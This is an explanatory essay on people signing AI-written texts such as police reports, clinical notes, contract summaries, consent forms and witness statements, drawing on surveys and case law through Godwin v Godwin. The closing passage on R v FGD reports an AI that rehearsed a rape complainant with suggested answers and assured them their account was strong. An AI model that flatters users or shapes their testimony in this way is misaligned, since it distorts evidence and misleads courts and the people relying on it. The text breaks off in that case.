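# Signing what an AI wrote: AI summaries in statements, records and consent

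## How people come to sign text that an AI wrote

An attestation is a formal act, such as a signature, an oath or a click on "I confirm", by which a person vouches that a text is true or is their own. Witnesses attest to statements, doctors to clinical notes, police officers to incident reports, and patients to consent forms. Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all of these texts, and the writer was often the signer or someone in the room with them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many of them from a recording of what people said. They also summarize long documents for people who then sign the original after reading only the summary.

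Institutions ask for attestations because an attested text is useful later. It fixes an account at a date, so a lawyer can compare what a witness remembers at trial with what she told the police in the first week. It also ties the account to a named person, so a court or an employer knows whom to question if the text turns out to be wrong, although people dispute how far the law should then hold that person to the words. Most importantly, an attestation lets strangers rely on the text. A prosecutor can decide on a charge, and an insurer can settle a claim, without speaking to anyone who was there. All of these uses presume that the signer knew what the text ought to contain and checked it. That presumption may not hold when software has picked the words, and the disagreements over AI-written records are mostly about how often it fails and what to do about it.

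### From speech to signature

The source is whatever the AI works from. In a clinic, it is the conversation between doctor and patient, picked up by a microphone. In policing, it is often the sound from an officer's body-worn camera. In 2025, EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group) reviewed user manuals and police records and found that Draft One, a report-writing product from the US company Axon, uses the sound but not the picture. The software therefore can't detect a knife on a table unless someone mentions it aloud. Officers can fill such gaps by typing or dictating further details, which Axon says the software either combines with the transcript or uses without one. The source can therefore be partly or wholly an officer's memory. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes other police products in which the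 officer types in the facts or answers questions in a spoken interview with the system.

A speech-recognition program then turns the speech into a transcript, ideally with a label for each speaker, and its mistakes carry through to every later step. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes (software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note), describes a test on dictated orthodontic records. One program changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Programs also frequently misrecognised or dropped "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can mean yes or no. When the source is a written document, such as a contract, the process skips transcription.

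Next the language model writes the first draft, which no person has edited yet. A transcript should match the speech, but writing a clinical note requires selecting what matters, putting it in order and deciding what can safely be left out, which O'Kane and colleagues stress takes judgment. The model now makes these choices first. In one comparison of products that they cite, the draft for a 15-minute visit was ready in about a minute. Draft One leaves bracketed gaps where the officer should add observations, though EFF points out that the officer can just as quickly delete the brackets.

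The signer then reads the draft, corrects it and signs. With Draft One, the officer signs an acknowledgement that the software generated the report and that they have reviewed it and made the edits needed to match their own recollection. When the officer pastes the text into the department's report and closes the window, the first draft disappears. Medical products differ in whether they keep the audio and transcript. The signed record, made up of the final text and the attestation, always remains.

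People may rely on that record years later, perhaps with nothing else to go on. The Federation of American Scientists notes that prosecutors use it to weigh charges, officers reread it before they testify, insurers use it to assess liability, and investigators study it when someone accuses an officer of misconduct. Fradella and White (2026) point out in *AI is writing police reports* that nearly all American convictions come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the main account on which a case ends. Without a trial, no witness can contradict it in court, and a mistake the officer misses when reading the report may go uncaught unless someone goes back to the recording.

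### Whose words, whose signature

The person who attests to a record (the signer) may or may not be the person whose words or experience it reports (the speaker). This greatly affects who could catch an error.

Sometimes a witness or claimant tells her story, someone else or some software writes it up, and she signs it. She is the best-placed person to check it because she knows what she said and meant. But reading a finished account is different from giving one, and this was a problem before AI. *Officer’s actions examined after contact with a vulnerable victim of domestic abuse* (2026), published by the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, describes a case from Kent in February 2021. A woman had experienced witness intimidation and harassment, and the police needed her statement urgently because the man had applied for bail. Before she arrived at the station, an officer drafted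 four pages on her behalf and emailed them to her, asking her to note what she wanted to change or add, which left her correcting an account instead of giving one.

AI makes drafts of that kind easy to produce. Police in Victoria, Australia, already use it on crime reports from the public, according to iTnews' *Vic Police uses AI to reformat community-submitted crime reports*. But some UK forces have been told to stop using AI to prepare court statements, AI Directory reported.

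AI scribes and Draft One are used in a second arrangement, where a professional signs an account of what someone else said. A doctor signs for a patient's description of her symptoms, and a police officer for what the victim, the suspect and the neighbour told him. It helps that the signer was present, but he is vouching for other people's words from memory, and those people may never see the text. Doctors who use scribes tend to accept this responsibility. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the family doctor Paul Forman insists that responsibility "still rests with the physician".

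A person may also sign a document after reading only an AI's summary of it. For example, a patient reads a one-page summary of a long consent form, or a customer reads a summary of a contract, and then signs the full version. The AI's text is not part of the signed record, so the document can be entirely accurate while an error in the summary leaves the signer mistaken about what it says. The signer can't catch that error from memory and would have to read the full document to find it, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

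Medical software is starting to make these arrangements harder to tell apart. O'Kane and colleagues list plain-language patient summaries and consent documentation with e-signatures among the features of scribe products, alongside the ordinary clinical note. If software drafts a consent form from the consultation, the patient who signs it is vouching partly for what the clinician told her.

### Omission, fabrication and alteration

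A record has high fidelity when it matches its source with nothing material left out, added or changed. In an invented example of a record that falls short, a witness to a road accident tells an officer, "I think he was maybe going forty, but I only looked up at the bang." The AI's draft, which she signs, reads, "The witness saw the car travelling at 40 mph."

| In the source | In the draft | Kind of change |
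|---|---|---|
| "but I only looked up at the bang" | (nothing) | Omission: the record leaves out something material |
| (nothing) | "saw the car travelling" | Fabrication: the record contains something with no basis in the source |
| "I think he was maybe going forty" | "at 40 mph" | Alteration: the record reports something with a changed meaning, speaker, number or degree of certainty |

If the speed limit was 30 mph and the driver is on trial, the omission probably does the most damage. The missing words about the bang show that the witness was not watching until the collision, and so had almost no chance to judge the speed. A defence lawyer would build the cross-examination on those words, but a lawyer who has only the signed record does not know they exist. The fabrication adds an observation that she never claimed to have made. A court has good reason to treat what a witness saw differently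 from what she worked out afterwards from the noise and the wreckage, and the draft presents a guess of that sort as eyewitness evidence. The alteration removes "I think" and "maybe", which show how little a court should rely on her figure, so the record puts the driver at ten miles an hour over the limit without qualification.

All of the changes make the witness sound more certain than she is. They can also hurt her, because if she repeats her original words at trial, the prosecutor can use the signed statement to suggest that she has changed her story, even though she hasn't.

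Not every difference matters. The software changed "he" to "the car", which won't affect the outcome of any case. It is harder to say whether the added unit matters. She said "forty" and the software added "mph", which is a fair inference in Britain or the United States. In Canada or Australia, she would have meant 40 km/h, or about 25 mph.

People often call fabrications "hallucinations". O'Kane and colleagues sort the errors in AI-written clinical notes into hallucinations and omissions, with omissions the more common. They have no separate category for alterations, which is a drawback because a real phrase with its meaning reversed can be as harmful as an invented one. Fradella and White recount an example that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. Police were testing Draft One on a past case, and it produced a draft in which a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made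 threats" against a woman's life. An officer checked the body-camera footage and found that the woman had mentioned threats only to say there were "no threats or anything like that", and the software had dropped the "no".

The boundaries between these kinds of error are not always clear. The Federation of American Scientists' memo describes a 2025 research project at Carnegie Mellon University in which the input for one assault case indicated that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility, and gave no reason. The AI's report said the victim had refused transport. The source supports the lack of transport, but the refusal is a fabrication, and a reader might infer from it that the injuries were slight or the victim uncooperative. The memo also mentions an officer in Utah who uploaded a recording with a film playing in the background and reportedly received a draft in which he turned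 into a frog. The software probably took words from the film and attached them to the officer, which would make the error an alteration of the speaker rather than pure invention. The frog did no harm because anyone would spot it, but a false "refused transport" is easy to miss because officers write phrases like it every week.

### How common the practice is

Medicine is further along than policing in using AI to write records. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question, 28% used AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20%. The two groups can overlap. Doximity, an online network for doctors, found a similar rise in the use of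 voice-based documentation tools such as AI scribes, which 29% of the physicians it surveyed used in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April.

Both surveys rely on doctors' self-reports. A study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, summarised by HealthDay (2026), covered 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions and counted 21% as adopters of AI scribes. In Canadian Healthcare Technology, the consultant Will Falk puts the Canadian figure at 28%, three-quarters of them daily users. A single employer can shift these totals. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, provides scribes to more than 25,000 doctors, advanced practice providers and pharmacists, according to KFF Health News. A fair estimate is that between a fifth and a third of North American doctors used AI scribes in early 2026, and given the trend the share is probably higher now.

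Police use of AI drafts was still new in August 2024, when the Associated Press (2024) reported on an Oklahoma City sergeant who let AI write the first draft of his report after a search with his dog. Such a report normally took him 30 to 45 minutes. By December 2026, Fradella and White write, hundreds of US departments were using Draft One. That is a small share of the country's more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, but a single department can produce many reports with it. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 Draft One reports from December 2024 to March 2025. During a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as a tenth of the narrative themselves.

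Canada has moved more cautiously. According to CTV News, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national force, ran a pilot in eight British Columbia detachments from August 2025 to January 2026, with 380 potential users and about 800 AI-assisted reports. According to rdnewsNOW's *Alberta, B.C. Mounties are using AI to write reports* (2026), officers in the two provinces were testing the software by June on cases ranging from traffic tickets to serious offences, but not on murder and other major crimes.

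It is hard to get a reliable count of police reports drafted with AI. Palm Beach County could count its own only because each one includes a searchable line disclosing the use of AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, a department that Axon has promoted as a customer, told EFF that they had no way to list theirs. Axon advertises usage reports that show an agency how many drafts each officer has generated, but these would be more useful to a police chief than to a defendant who wants to know whether AI wrote the report in his case.

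## The case that whoever signs answers for the text

Police in Lafayette could not list the reports their officers had drafted with AI. One view of AI-written records holds that this hardly matters, because whoever signs a text answers for all of it, whether the words came from the signer, a secretary, a template or a language model. Courts have treated signed contracts roughly this way for centuries, and some lawyers and medical bodies now apply the same idea to AI drafts.

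### Why hold people to what they sign

Strangers can rely on a signed text only if the signature binds the signer. If she could disown the text by proving that she never read it, a lender or an insurer would have to find out how she came to sign it before they could safely act on it.

The High Court of Australia's *Toll (FGCT) Pty Ltd v Alphapharm Pty Ltd* (2004) gives a full modern statement of this argument from reliance. The case arose from the transport of flu vaccine. A medical wholesaler's representative had signed a carrier's credit application directly below a request to read the conditions on the back. He did not read them, and they included clauses that excluded the carrier's liability. The lower courts held that the carrier could use those clauses only if it had done enough to bring them to his notice. The High Court disagreed. The judges reasoned that a person who signs a document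 he knows will affect legal relations gives its readers to understand that he has either read and approved the contents or is willing to take the chance of being bound by them. Either way, readers can act on the document. The judges accepted that people often sign legal instruments without reading or understanding every term, but thought it would cause "serious mischief" if third parties could no longer assume that such instruments were legally effective.

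Supporters of the view can add that the signer is usually better placed to check the text than anyone who receives it later, and that she can wait to sign until she has checked it. Chief Justice Latham wrote in a 1948 judgment, which the High Court quoted with approval, that a man who does not want to be held to a document should refuse to sign it until he understands it.

If the law excused people who had not read what they signed, careless signers would also be better off than careful ones. A careless signer could keep the contract if it turned out well and disown it if it did not, and the other side could rarely prove that she had read it. The carrier in *Toll* had no way of knowing what the wholesaler's representative had read. AI would make the excuse easier to fake. Someone who regretted a contract could run it through a chatbot until a summary contained a convenient mistake, then swear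 that she had relied on it.

I find these arguments convincing for contracts,

 a sceptical judge might say, but much less so for statements of fact. A court can hold a customer to an exclusion clause that she never read, and the clause then operates exactly as if she had read it. No court can make a car have travelled at 40 mph by holding a witness to her statement. People who rely on a factual record need the signer to have known the facts and checked the text, and a signature on an unread page gives them only someone to blame. The High Court did say that the importance of signing extends beyond contracts, but it was speaking of instruments that take their legal effect from the signature. For witness statements and clinical notes, the view therefore depends heavily on the claim that responsibility makes people check, which is an empirical question.

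### Lawyers' pleadings and doctors' notes

Lawyers have taken this idea furthest. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report for consultation, considers whether England and Wales need court rules on AI. It proposes none for statements of case (the documents that set out a claim or defence) or for written legal arguments. Its working group of judges and lawyers thinks it is enough for the document to bear the name of the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it.

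In the United States, the federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page, and a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania also wants to know which passages the AI generated and with what tool. The English group was not convinced that pleadings need such declarations. AI is becoming so built into legal software that it may soon be hard to tell when a lawyer has used it, and a declaration could lead to more questions for the court and more delay. The group also worried that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. On this reasoning, disclosure can weaken a signature, because both readers and the lawyer may start to treat the text as partly the machine's.

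Garfield Law, an English firm, already uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents, including particulars of claim, and its regulator required it to designate solicitors who remain accountable. The Civil Justice Council asks whether the same approach would do for translations of witness statements, with no further enquiry needed if a translator who has used AI signs to say that the translation is accurate.

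Lawyers are a favourable case for the view, though, because their signature is evidently not the only safeguard. They have professional duties not to mislead the court, judges can punish them, and an opponent reads every line looking for mistakes. A pleading also puts forward a party's case, whereas a witness statement is evidence. The group proposes a stricter rule for trial witness statements, which should be in the witness's own words. It leaves aside people who represent themselves, observing that judges cannot rely on professional duties with them as they can with lawyers.

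A pleading may carry the client's signature as well as the lawyer's. In English civil procedure, the client sometimes signs a statement of truth, which declares that she believes the facts in the document are true. She may then be vouching for a story that her lawyer's software put together, though she lacks the lawyer's training and habit of checking.

Medical bodies make a similar argument about clinical notes. Henry's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports on *Raphael v. Mantei*, a 2026 case in Washington state. Gail Raphael wanted the recording of a telehealth visit that ended with her doctor saying she was withdrawing from Raphael's care. The clinic used an AI scribe called DAX. The American Medical Association and two Washington associations, representing doctors and hospitals, told the court that only the doctor's final note counted as the record.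 They wrote that the preliminary material "does not contain a practitioner's professional judgment". On August 7 the trial judge ruled that the recording served an "administrative purpose" and that state law did not entitle Raphael to it.

The medical bodies' position is consistent: nobody is responsible for the draft until the doctor has reviewed it, and then she is responsible for the whole note. But patients and other doctors have to trust her review without seeing the material that would show how well she did it. An opposing lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a few minutes, while a patient who suspects a mistake in her medical notes may have only her memory to set against the doctor's signature. The ruling is narrow, since it is one trial judge's reading of one state's law on access to records.

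### The duty to read

The classic English authority is the Divisional Court's decision in *L'Estrange v. F. Graucob, Limited* (1934). A café owner in Llandudno, Wales, signed a "Sales Agreement" to buy a cigarette machine without reading it, and a clause in small print excluded every implied warranty. The machine did not work properly, but the court found for the seller. Lord Justice Scrutton held that once a party has signed a contract, it is "wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not", unless there was fraud or misrepresentation.

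Lawyers call this a duty to read. People who sign without reading take the risk that they won't like the terms, although nobody can sue them for not reading. US law starts from the same rule. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of contract law, a person who assents to a written contract generally can't escape terms she doesn't know about by saying that she didn't read them.

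An AI summary does not change this rule. A customer who spends ten minutes with a careful summary has made far more effort than the café owner did, but she still has not read the contract. *Foreman v Great Western Railway Company*, an 1878 case that the High Court of Australia cites, suggests how a court might regard her. A farmer or dealer sent his cattle by rail with a drover who could not read, and the drover signed a contract with an exclusion clause. The judges held the employer to the clause as if he had signed it himself without reading it. He had chosen whom to send, just as a customer who relies on a chatbot's summary has chosen what to rely on, and the company she contracts with has no more reason than the railway did to know how good her choice was.

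The result can be harsh, but the High Court of Australia noted that most common law jurisdictions now have statutes under which courts can relieve hardship in particular contracts. The judges concluded that where legislatures have provided for the hard cases, courts have less reason to loosen the general rule themselves.

### When someone misdescribes the document

Several exceptions to the duty to read began with someone who signed a document after hearing a bad summary of it.

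In *Thoroughgood's Case* (1582), an illiterate man, Thoroughgood, was about to seal a document in favour of William Chicken, who owed him arrears on an annuity. The Appellate Court of Illinois' *Smentek v. Cornhauser* (1885) recounts that Thomas Ward began to read the document aloud, but before he had finished a line, John Ward took it from him and offered to explain it to Thoroughgood and "make you understand it better than you can by hearing it read". John said that it released Chicken only from the arrears of rent. Thoroughgood replied that if that was all, he was content, and handed the document over. In fact it released every claim he had against Chicken. The 1582 court held that the document was not Thoroughgood's deed, and that it did not matter whether the false account came from the other party or from a stranger.

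John Ward offered much the same thing as an AI summary, and software could easily make his mistake of describing a broad release as a narrow one. The case is difficult to apply today because Thoroughgood was illiterate and could not have checked the document, whereas most people who read an AI summary could open the full text. Even in his day the protection had limits. According to a summary of *Thoroughgood's case*, an illiterate person who signed without asking anyone to read the document to him was bound by it.

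The closest modern parallels are a blind person who has a phone read out the main points of a lease and a migrant who signs after using an AI translation. Courts still help people in similar positions. In a case reported by Estates Gazette, a man who could not understand English relied on those present when he signed a property transfer, and the judges accepted that he had acted responsibly and carefully in his circumstances. But under *Norwich and Peterborough Building Society v Stead* (1993), the signer must prove he took such care, even if he is illiterate. Whether trusting a translation app is careful enough would probably depend on how reliable the app was known to be, what was at stake and whether a human interpreter was available.

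Thoroughgood's defence grew into a doctrine called *non est factum*, Latin for "it is not my deed". If it succeeds, the document is void, and even an innocent person who paid for rights under it cannot enforce it. The House of Lords set narrow limits on the doctrine in *Gallie v Lee* (1970), usually cited as *Saunders v Anglia Building Society*. Mrs Gallie, a widow of 78, wanted to give her house to her nephew. His business associate, Lee, brought her a document to sign. She had broken her glasses, asked what it was, and believed him when he said it was a deed of gift to the nephew. It actually transferred the house to Lee for £3,000, which he never paid. Lee mortgaged the house to a building society for £2,000, spent the money on his debts and stopped making the mortgage payments.

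The Lords sided with the building society, which had lent money believing that the transfer was genuine. They held that the signer must show that the document was radically different from what she thought she was signing, and that she had not been careless. Connell (2016), in *Not My Doctrine?*, quotes Lord Reid's remark that the defence is certainly not for a man of full capacity who was "too busy or too lazy" to examine the document. In general, such a man also could not say that he had relied on someone he trusted.

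That rules out most people who use AI summaries, since they use them to save the time that reading would take. The size of the error matters too. Viscount Dilhorne thought it was not enough for a document to differ in some respects from what the signer expected, so a summary that skipped an exclusion clause would not make the contract void, though a worse mistake might. In the Illinois case, the defendants said that they were illiterate or unable to read English, and that a man named Jankowsky had told them a document making them his guarantors was just a job recommendation. The appeal court held that the trial judge had been wrong to stop them from contesting the guarantee. An AI that described a guarantee as a character reference would be making a comparable error.

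*Curtis v. Chemical Cleaning and Dyeing Co* (1951) is much more useful to someone misled by an ordinary AI summary. Mrs Curtis took a white satin wedding dress to be cleaned, and a shop assistant asked her to sign a "Receipt". When she asked why, the assistant told her, in effect, that the cleaners would not accept liability for certain risks, including damage to the beads and sequins. The document actually excluded liability for any damage, "howsoever arising". The dress came back stained, and the Court of Appeal upheld an award of £32 10s. Lord Justice Denning held that any words or conduct that gave a false impression of the clause counted as misrepresentation, even if the assistant had misled the customer innocently. This included statements that were "literally true but practically false" because of what they left out.

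This fits an AI summary well if the business that wants the signature supplies it. Suppose a dry cleaner's website offers customers an AI summary of its terms, and the summary mentions beads and sequins but omits the rest of the clause. The software has no intention to deceive, but the shop assistant had none either, and the customer gets the same false impression. Denning would still have let the cleaners rely on the clause for beads and sequins. On that approach, the business would in practice get the contract its summary described.

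Who supplied the summary therefore matters a great deal, though not under every doctrine. Connell points out that when someone claims misrepresentation or duress, judges normally ask what the party enforcing the contract did or knew, but in *non est factum* they look only at the signer and the explanation she received.

| Who supplied the faulty AI summary | Likely position in contract law |
|---|---|
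| The party that wants the signature | It probably can't rely on a term that its summary concealed, as in *Curtis v. Chemical Cleaning and Dyeing Co* |
| The signer, using her own chatbot | The contract stands, unless the document was radically different from the summary and she took proper care |
| An outsider, such as an app maker with no part in the deal | In England, much the same as if she had used her own chatbot, unless the other party was responsible for the summary or knew of the mistake |

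American law may be slightly more favorable to the signer in the last situation. Under the Restatement, she can sometimes cancel a contract because someone outside it misled her on an important point. She loses that right if the other party, acting in good faith and with no reason to know of the misstatement, has already given something of value or relied materially on the deal.

Businesses will no doubt print a warning under their summaries that AI makes mistakes and that customers should read the full terms. This might help them, because in *Toll* the request to read the conditions made the signer's position worse. But a general warning seems a weak answer to a case like Mrs Curtis's. She could also have read her receipt, and she won because the shop assistant had given her a specific reason to think she knew what it contained.

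The same reasoning creates a problem for the view when applied to evidence. The organisation that wants a signature often also provides the software. If an officer hands a witness an AI draft and tells her that it is just what she said, he is describing the document to her much as the shop assistant described the receipt. *Curtis* does not decide what a court should do with her statement, because it concerned an exemption clause. Still, it would be odd for the police to hold her to an error that their software made and their officer vouched for. The prosecutor and jurors who read the statement later are more like the building society, since they misled nobody and have only the signature to go on.

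### Wills

The person making a will, the testator, must both sign it and know and approve of its contents, which means that the will must represent what she intended to do with her property. In *Gill v Woodall & Ors* (2010), the Court of Appeal held a will invalid even though a solicitor had prepared it and read it aloud to the woman who signed it.

Joyce Gill and her husband made matching wills in 1993. Each left everything to the other, and then to the RSPCA, an animal charity. Their only child, Christine, got nothing. By the time Mrs Gill died in 2006, her farm was worth well over £1 million. Christine and her husband had done years of unpaid work on it, and Mrs Gill had once called the charity "a waste of time". People may leave their property unfairly, so these facts alone would not have defeated the will. The important fact was that Mrs Gill had severe agoraphobia. A psychiatrist gave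 evidence that she would have been close to panic in the solicitor's office and desperate to go home.

The trial judge believed that the solicitor had explained the will clause by clause, and Christine's mother might have been able to follow that. The appeal judges found that he had read it straight through, as he normally did, and that she could not have taken it in. The gift to the charity was in a single sentence of more than a hundred words, most of them about trustees and the sale of assets. There was no evidence that she had read the draft the solicitor posted to the farm. Years later, when Christine asked about the will, her mother told her only that she and her husband had left each other the farm.

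Lord Neuberger, who gave the judgment, said there is a "very strong presumption" that a will represents the testator's intentions if a solicitor prepared it and read it over to her. He warned that disappointed relatives can usually find some evidence that a will was a mistake, and that the one person who could settle the matter is dead. Even so, the Court of Appeal held that reading and signing a will are not conclusive, and that a court should weigh them with all the other facts.

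The argument from reliance is weaker for wills than for contracts. A charity that receives a legacy has usually paid nothing for it, so it loses only a windfall if the will fails. It therefore makes sense for judges to look harder at what the testator understood. Someone who signs an AI-drafted will after reading only the AI's summary would risk her wishes not being carried out. If the summary left out a gift, her family could argue that she never knew of it, and no solicitor would have read the will over to her, which could have been evidence that she did.

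A good summary, though, might have served Mrs Gill better than the reading did. She could perhaps have grasped, from one plain sentence, that the farm would go to the RSPCA and Christine would get nothing. Courts are also willing to consider the instructions a testator gave before signing. In *Perrins v Holland and Others* (2010), a man had the mental capacity to make a will when he gave his instructions, but had lost it by the time he signed. The Court of Appeal upheld the will because it followed those instructions. For an AI-drafted will, the conversation in which the testator explained her wishes could be the best evidence of whether the text was hers.

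### Consent to medical treatment

In medicine, the patient signs the consent form, but the doctor answers for whether she understood it. The signature itself can mean little. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a leading American case decided by the D.C. Circuit, a surgeon proposed a back operation for a 19-year-old man without telling him that it carried a risk of paralysis of around 1%. According to Quimbee's *Canterbury v. Spence*, a summary for law students, the surgeon told the patient's mother by phone that the operation was no more serious than any other, and she signed the consent form after the operation. The court described true consent as "the informed exercise of a choice", which requires a chance to weigh the options and their risks. ACEP Now, a publication for emergency doctors, concludes that informed consent is a duty to communicate rather than a form.

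Medical Protection's *Consent*, a guide for doctors in England, similarly explains that a completed form is some evidence that a patient consented but does not prove that the consent was valid. A patient can usually give valid consent by speaking, without a form.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to ensure that patients know of any material risk and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The case concerned Nadine Montgomery, a pregnant woman with diabetes who faced a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not mention the risk because she believed that most women who knew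 of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests.

The judges added that doctors do not fulfil this duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information", still less by routinely asking for a signature. An AI summary might help by turning ten pages of risks into one page that a patient will actually read. But it may choose the wrong risks, and *Montgomery* shows how easily that can happen. The lower courts had concentrated on grave injury to the baby, which was unlikely; the risk of nerve damage to the baby's arm was about 1 in 500. The Supreme Court held that they should have asked about shoulder dystocia itself, a much more common emergency that could be traumatic and dangerous for the mother even if the baby was unharmed. A summary that listed only the possible injuries and their percentages would have repeated the lower courts' mistake, even if every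 number were correct.

A standard summary also can't account for what a particular patient cares about. The court said that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material, because that also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life and what else she could choose. A slight risk of hoarseness after throat surgery may matter much more to a singer than to an accountant. The doctor can find out what matters to the patient by talking to her, and may notice then if the summary has misled her.

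Critics object that consultations are too short for such discussions. The judges answered that the law has to make hurried doctors pause. They did allow an exception for patients who make it clear that they would rather not hear the risks. A patient who asks for only the summary does not fall under this exception, because she still wants the information, in a form she can manage. Her doctor must therefore take reasonable care that the summary includes the risks that matter to her.

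## The case that evidence must stay in the witness's own words

A second view of AI-written records is that a witness's wording is part of the evidence, so software should neither supply nor improve it, however carefully the witness reads the result before signing. The wording matters because a witness statement should record a memory, whereas a contract or consent form records a decision, for which a signer can adopt someone else's words.

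In the invented example, the AI changed the witness's "maybe going forty" to "at 40 mph". The lawyer who questions her may never learn that she said "maybe", and if he challenges the figure anyway, she can answer that the AI chose the phrase. EFF has a similar worry about police officers. A department can punish an officer severely for lying in a report, but it may go easier on one who blames the AI, and nobody else can tell whether the officer or the AI wrote the sentence.

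In English civil trials, a witness's signed statement normally replaces the answers she would have given to her own side's lawyer, known as evidence in chief. Most of what she says aloud is in reply to the other side's questions. If software wrote the statement, the judge may never hear the account as she would have told it.

Rewriting may also change what she remembers. A witness who reads a tidy version of events several times can come to believe it, and will then defend it sincerely under cross-examination. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), an article in a journal for Queensland lawyers, cites research by Samantha Chan and colleagues in which conversational AI amplified false memories in witness interviews. The danger is older than AI, and English judges had already written rules against it.

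### Practice Direction 57AC

Practice Direction 57AC governs trial witness statements signed on or after 6 April 2021 in the Business and Property Courts of England and Wales. According to Allen & Overy's *Reforms to witness statements* (2021), it grew out of a working group formed in 2018, when Commercial Court judges worried that statements often failed to give them the best evidence at a reasonable cost. Littleton Chambers' *Are these really your own words?* (2021) quotes a judge's complaint about an 87-page statement in *One Blackfriars*. He estimated that two-thirds of it consisted of long excerpts from documents or the witness's comments on them, which largely buried her own recollection.

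The general rules for civil courts already required statements to be in the witness's own words, if practicable. The practice direction, published by the Ministry of Justice, adds a method for preparing such statements. It treats memory as "fluid and malleable", and open to influences that the witness may not notice. The lawyer should interview her with open questions and keep a full record of her answers. He may then write the statement himself, but its content should not go beyond that record. If something is missing, he should ask her about it without suggesting an answer. He should not propose content for her "approval, amendment or rejection". The statement should go through as few drafts as practicable, because repeatedly revisiting a draft "may corrupt rather than improve recollection".

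The witness then signs a confirmation that the statement sets out only her personal knowledge and recollection, "in my own words". The lawyer certifies that he has explained the rules to her and believes the statement complies. If it does not comply, the court can strike it out, order a new draft, penalise the party in costs or make the witness give her evidence in chief aloud.

Most AI drafting tools propose text and ask the user to approve, amend or reject it, which is how the practice direction tells lawyers not to work. If the text contains anything that was not in the interview, the witness is being asked to agree with a suggestion, even if the suggestion is true.

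The "own words" requirement does, however, allow a lawyer to choose the structure and write the sentences rather than produce a transcript, provided that what they report came from the witness. The confirmation the witness signs sounds stricter than that, and this difference has caused much of the trouble over AI.

### Godwin v Godwin

In April 2026, Judge Klein had to decide how far to trust two statements that their authors had run through ChatGPT. The High Court case, *William Quentin Godwin v Jason Peter Godwin* (2026), was about what should happen to the body of Michael Godwin, who had died the previous November aged 95. His two surviving sons, neither of whom had a lawyer, disagreed. William wanted a cremation in England, while Jason wanted a burial at Hargeville in northern France, where a former partner had once reserved a plot for their father.

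Another judge had ordered both sides to follow Practice Direction 57AC and warned that the court might exclude statements that broke it or give them less weight. Jason and his former wife, who gave evidence for him, disclosed in their statements that they had used a "digital assistant" for grammar, spelling and "presentation". The assistant was ChatGPT, and each claimed to have written a first draft and uploaded it. They said ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words.

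On that account ChatGPT had done very little, and Judge Klein was not convinced. Both witnesses struck him as sophisticated enough to have used a word processor's spelling and grammar checker. The phrase "digital assistant" also bothered him, because people do not usually call an AI tool that in conversation. He could not rule out that ChatGPT had contributed the phrase, or that Jason had chosen it to obscure what he had done.

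The first drafts could have largely settled the question. If the witnesses were right, the drafts would have matched the signed statements word for word, which anyone could have checked in a few minutes. But the judge did not have the drafts, and Practice Direction 57AC does not require witnesses to keep them. He concluded that he could not be sure either statement was in its author's own words.

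The effect on their evidence is less clear than some accounts of the case suggest. *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the court as giving the statements less weight, but Judge Klein wrote that he had to approach the evidence "cautiously", and he did not exclude it. ChatGPT was the only reason he gave for caution about the former wife's evidence. He had another reason in Jason's case, because Jason had distressed his frail father in a recorded phone call with unfounded claims about William's plans.

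Both witnesses said that Michael had often told them he wanted to be buried in France. The judge rejected this because nothing corroborated it, and did not mention ChatGPT at that point. He gave the same reason for rejecting William's main claim about their father's wishes, that bringing his body back to France would be a waste of money, although he did not criticise William for using AI. Jason's evidence would therefore quite possibly have failed anyway. The judge ordered a burial in England, largely because of the delay in moving the body and because hardly anyone was likely to visit a grave in Hargeville.

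The same judgment contains a better example of why wording matters, though it doesn't involve AI. A month before he died, Michael signed a letter asking a French court to annul a ruling about his guardianship. William's written evidence was that he had been "present" when the letter was prepared. At the hearing, he said that he had typed it at his father's dictation and made perhaps three suggestions about phrasing. Judge Klein did not believe either version. The letter made a complicated argument about jurisdiction in language similar to William's own in the lawsuit, while recordings from that summer and autumn showed that Michael was confused and struggled to express himself. The judge was sure that William had composed the letter alone, and gave it no weight despite Michael's signature. If William had asked a chatbot to write it, the letter might not have resembled his own writing, and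 the judge would have had one less clue.

### A complainant who rehearsed with a chatbot

AI can also affect what a witness says aloud. In *R v FGD* (2026), a Court of Appeal case, the complainant in a rape trial was the only prosecution witness. After the defence challenged the complainant about where they had been that evening, the complainant produced screenshots from their cloud storage, and the trial judge ordered a download of their phone. The download contained two documents with a summary of the complainant's account and 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The complainant said they had put material into an AI to prepare for court. The text included a promise to show them "how strong and consistent your account actually is", which was for the jury to decide.

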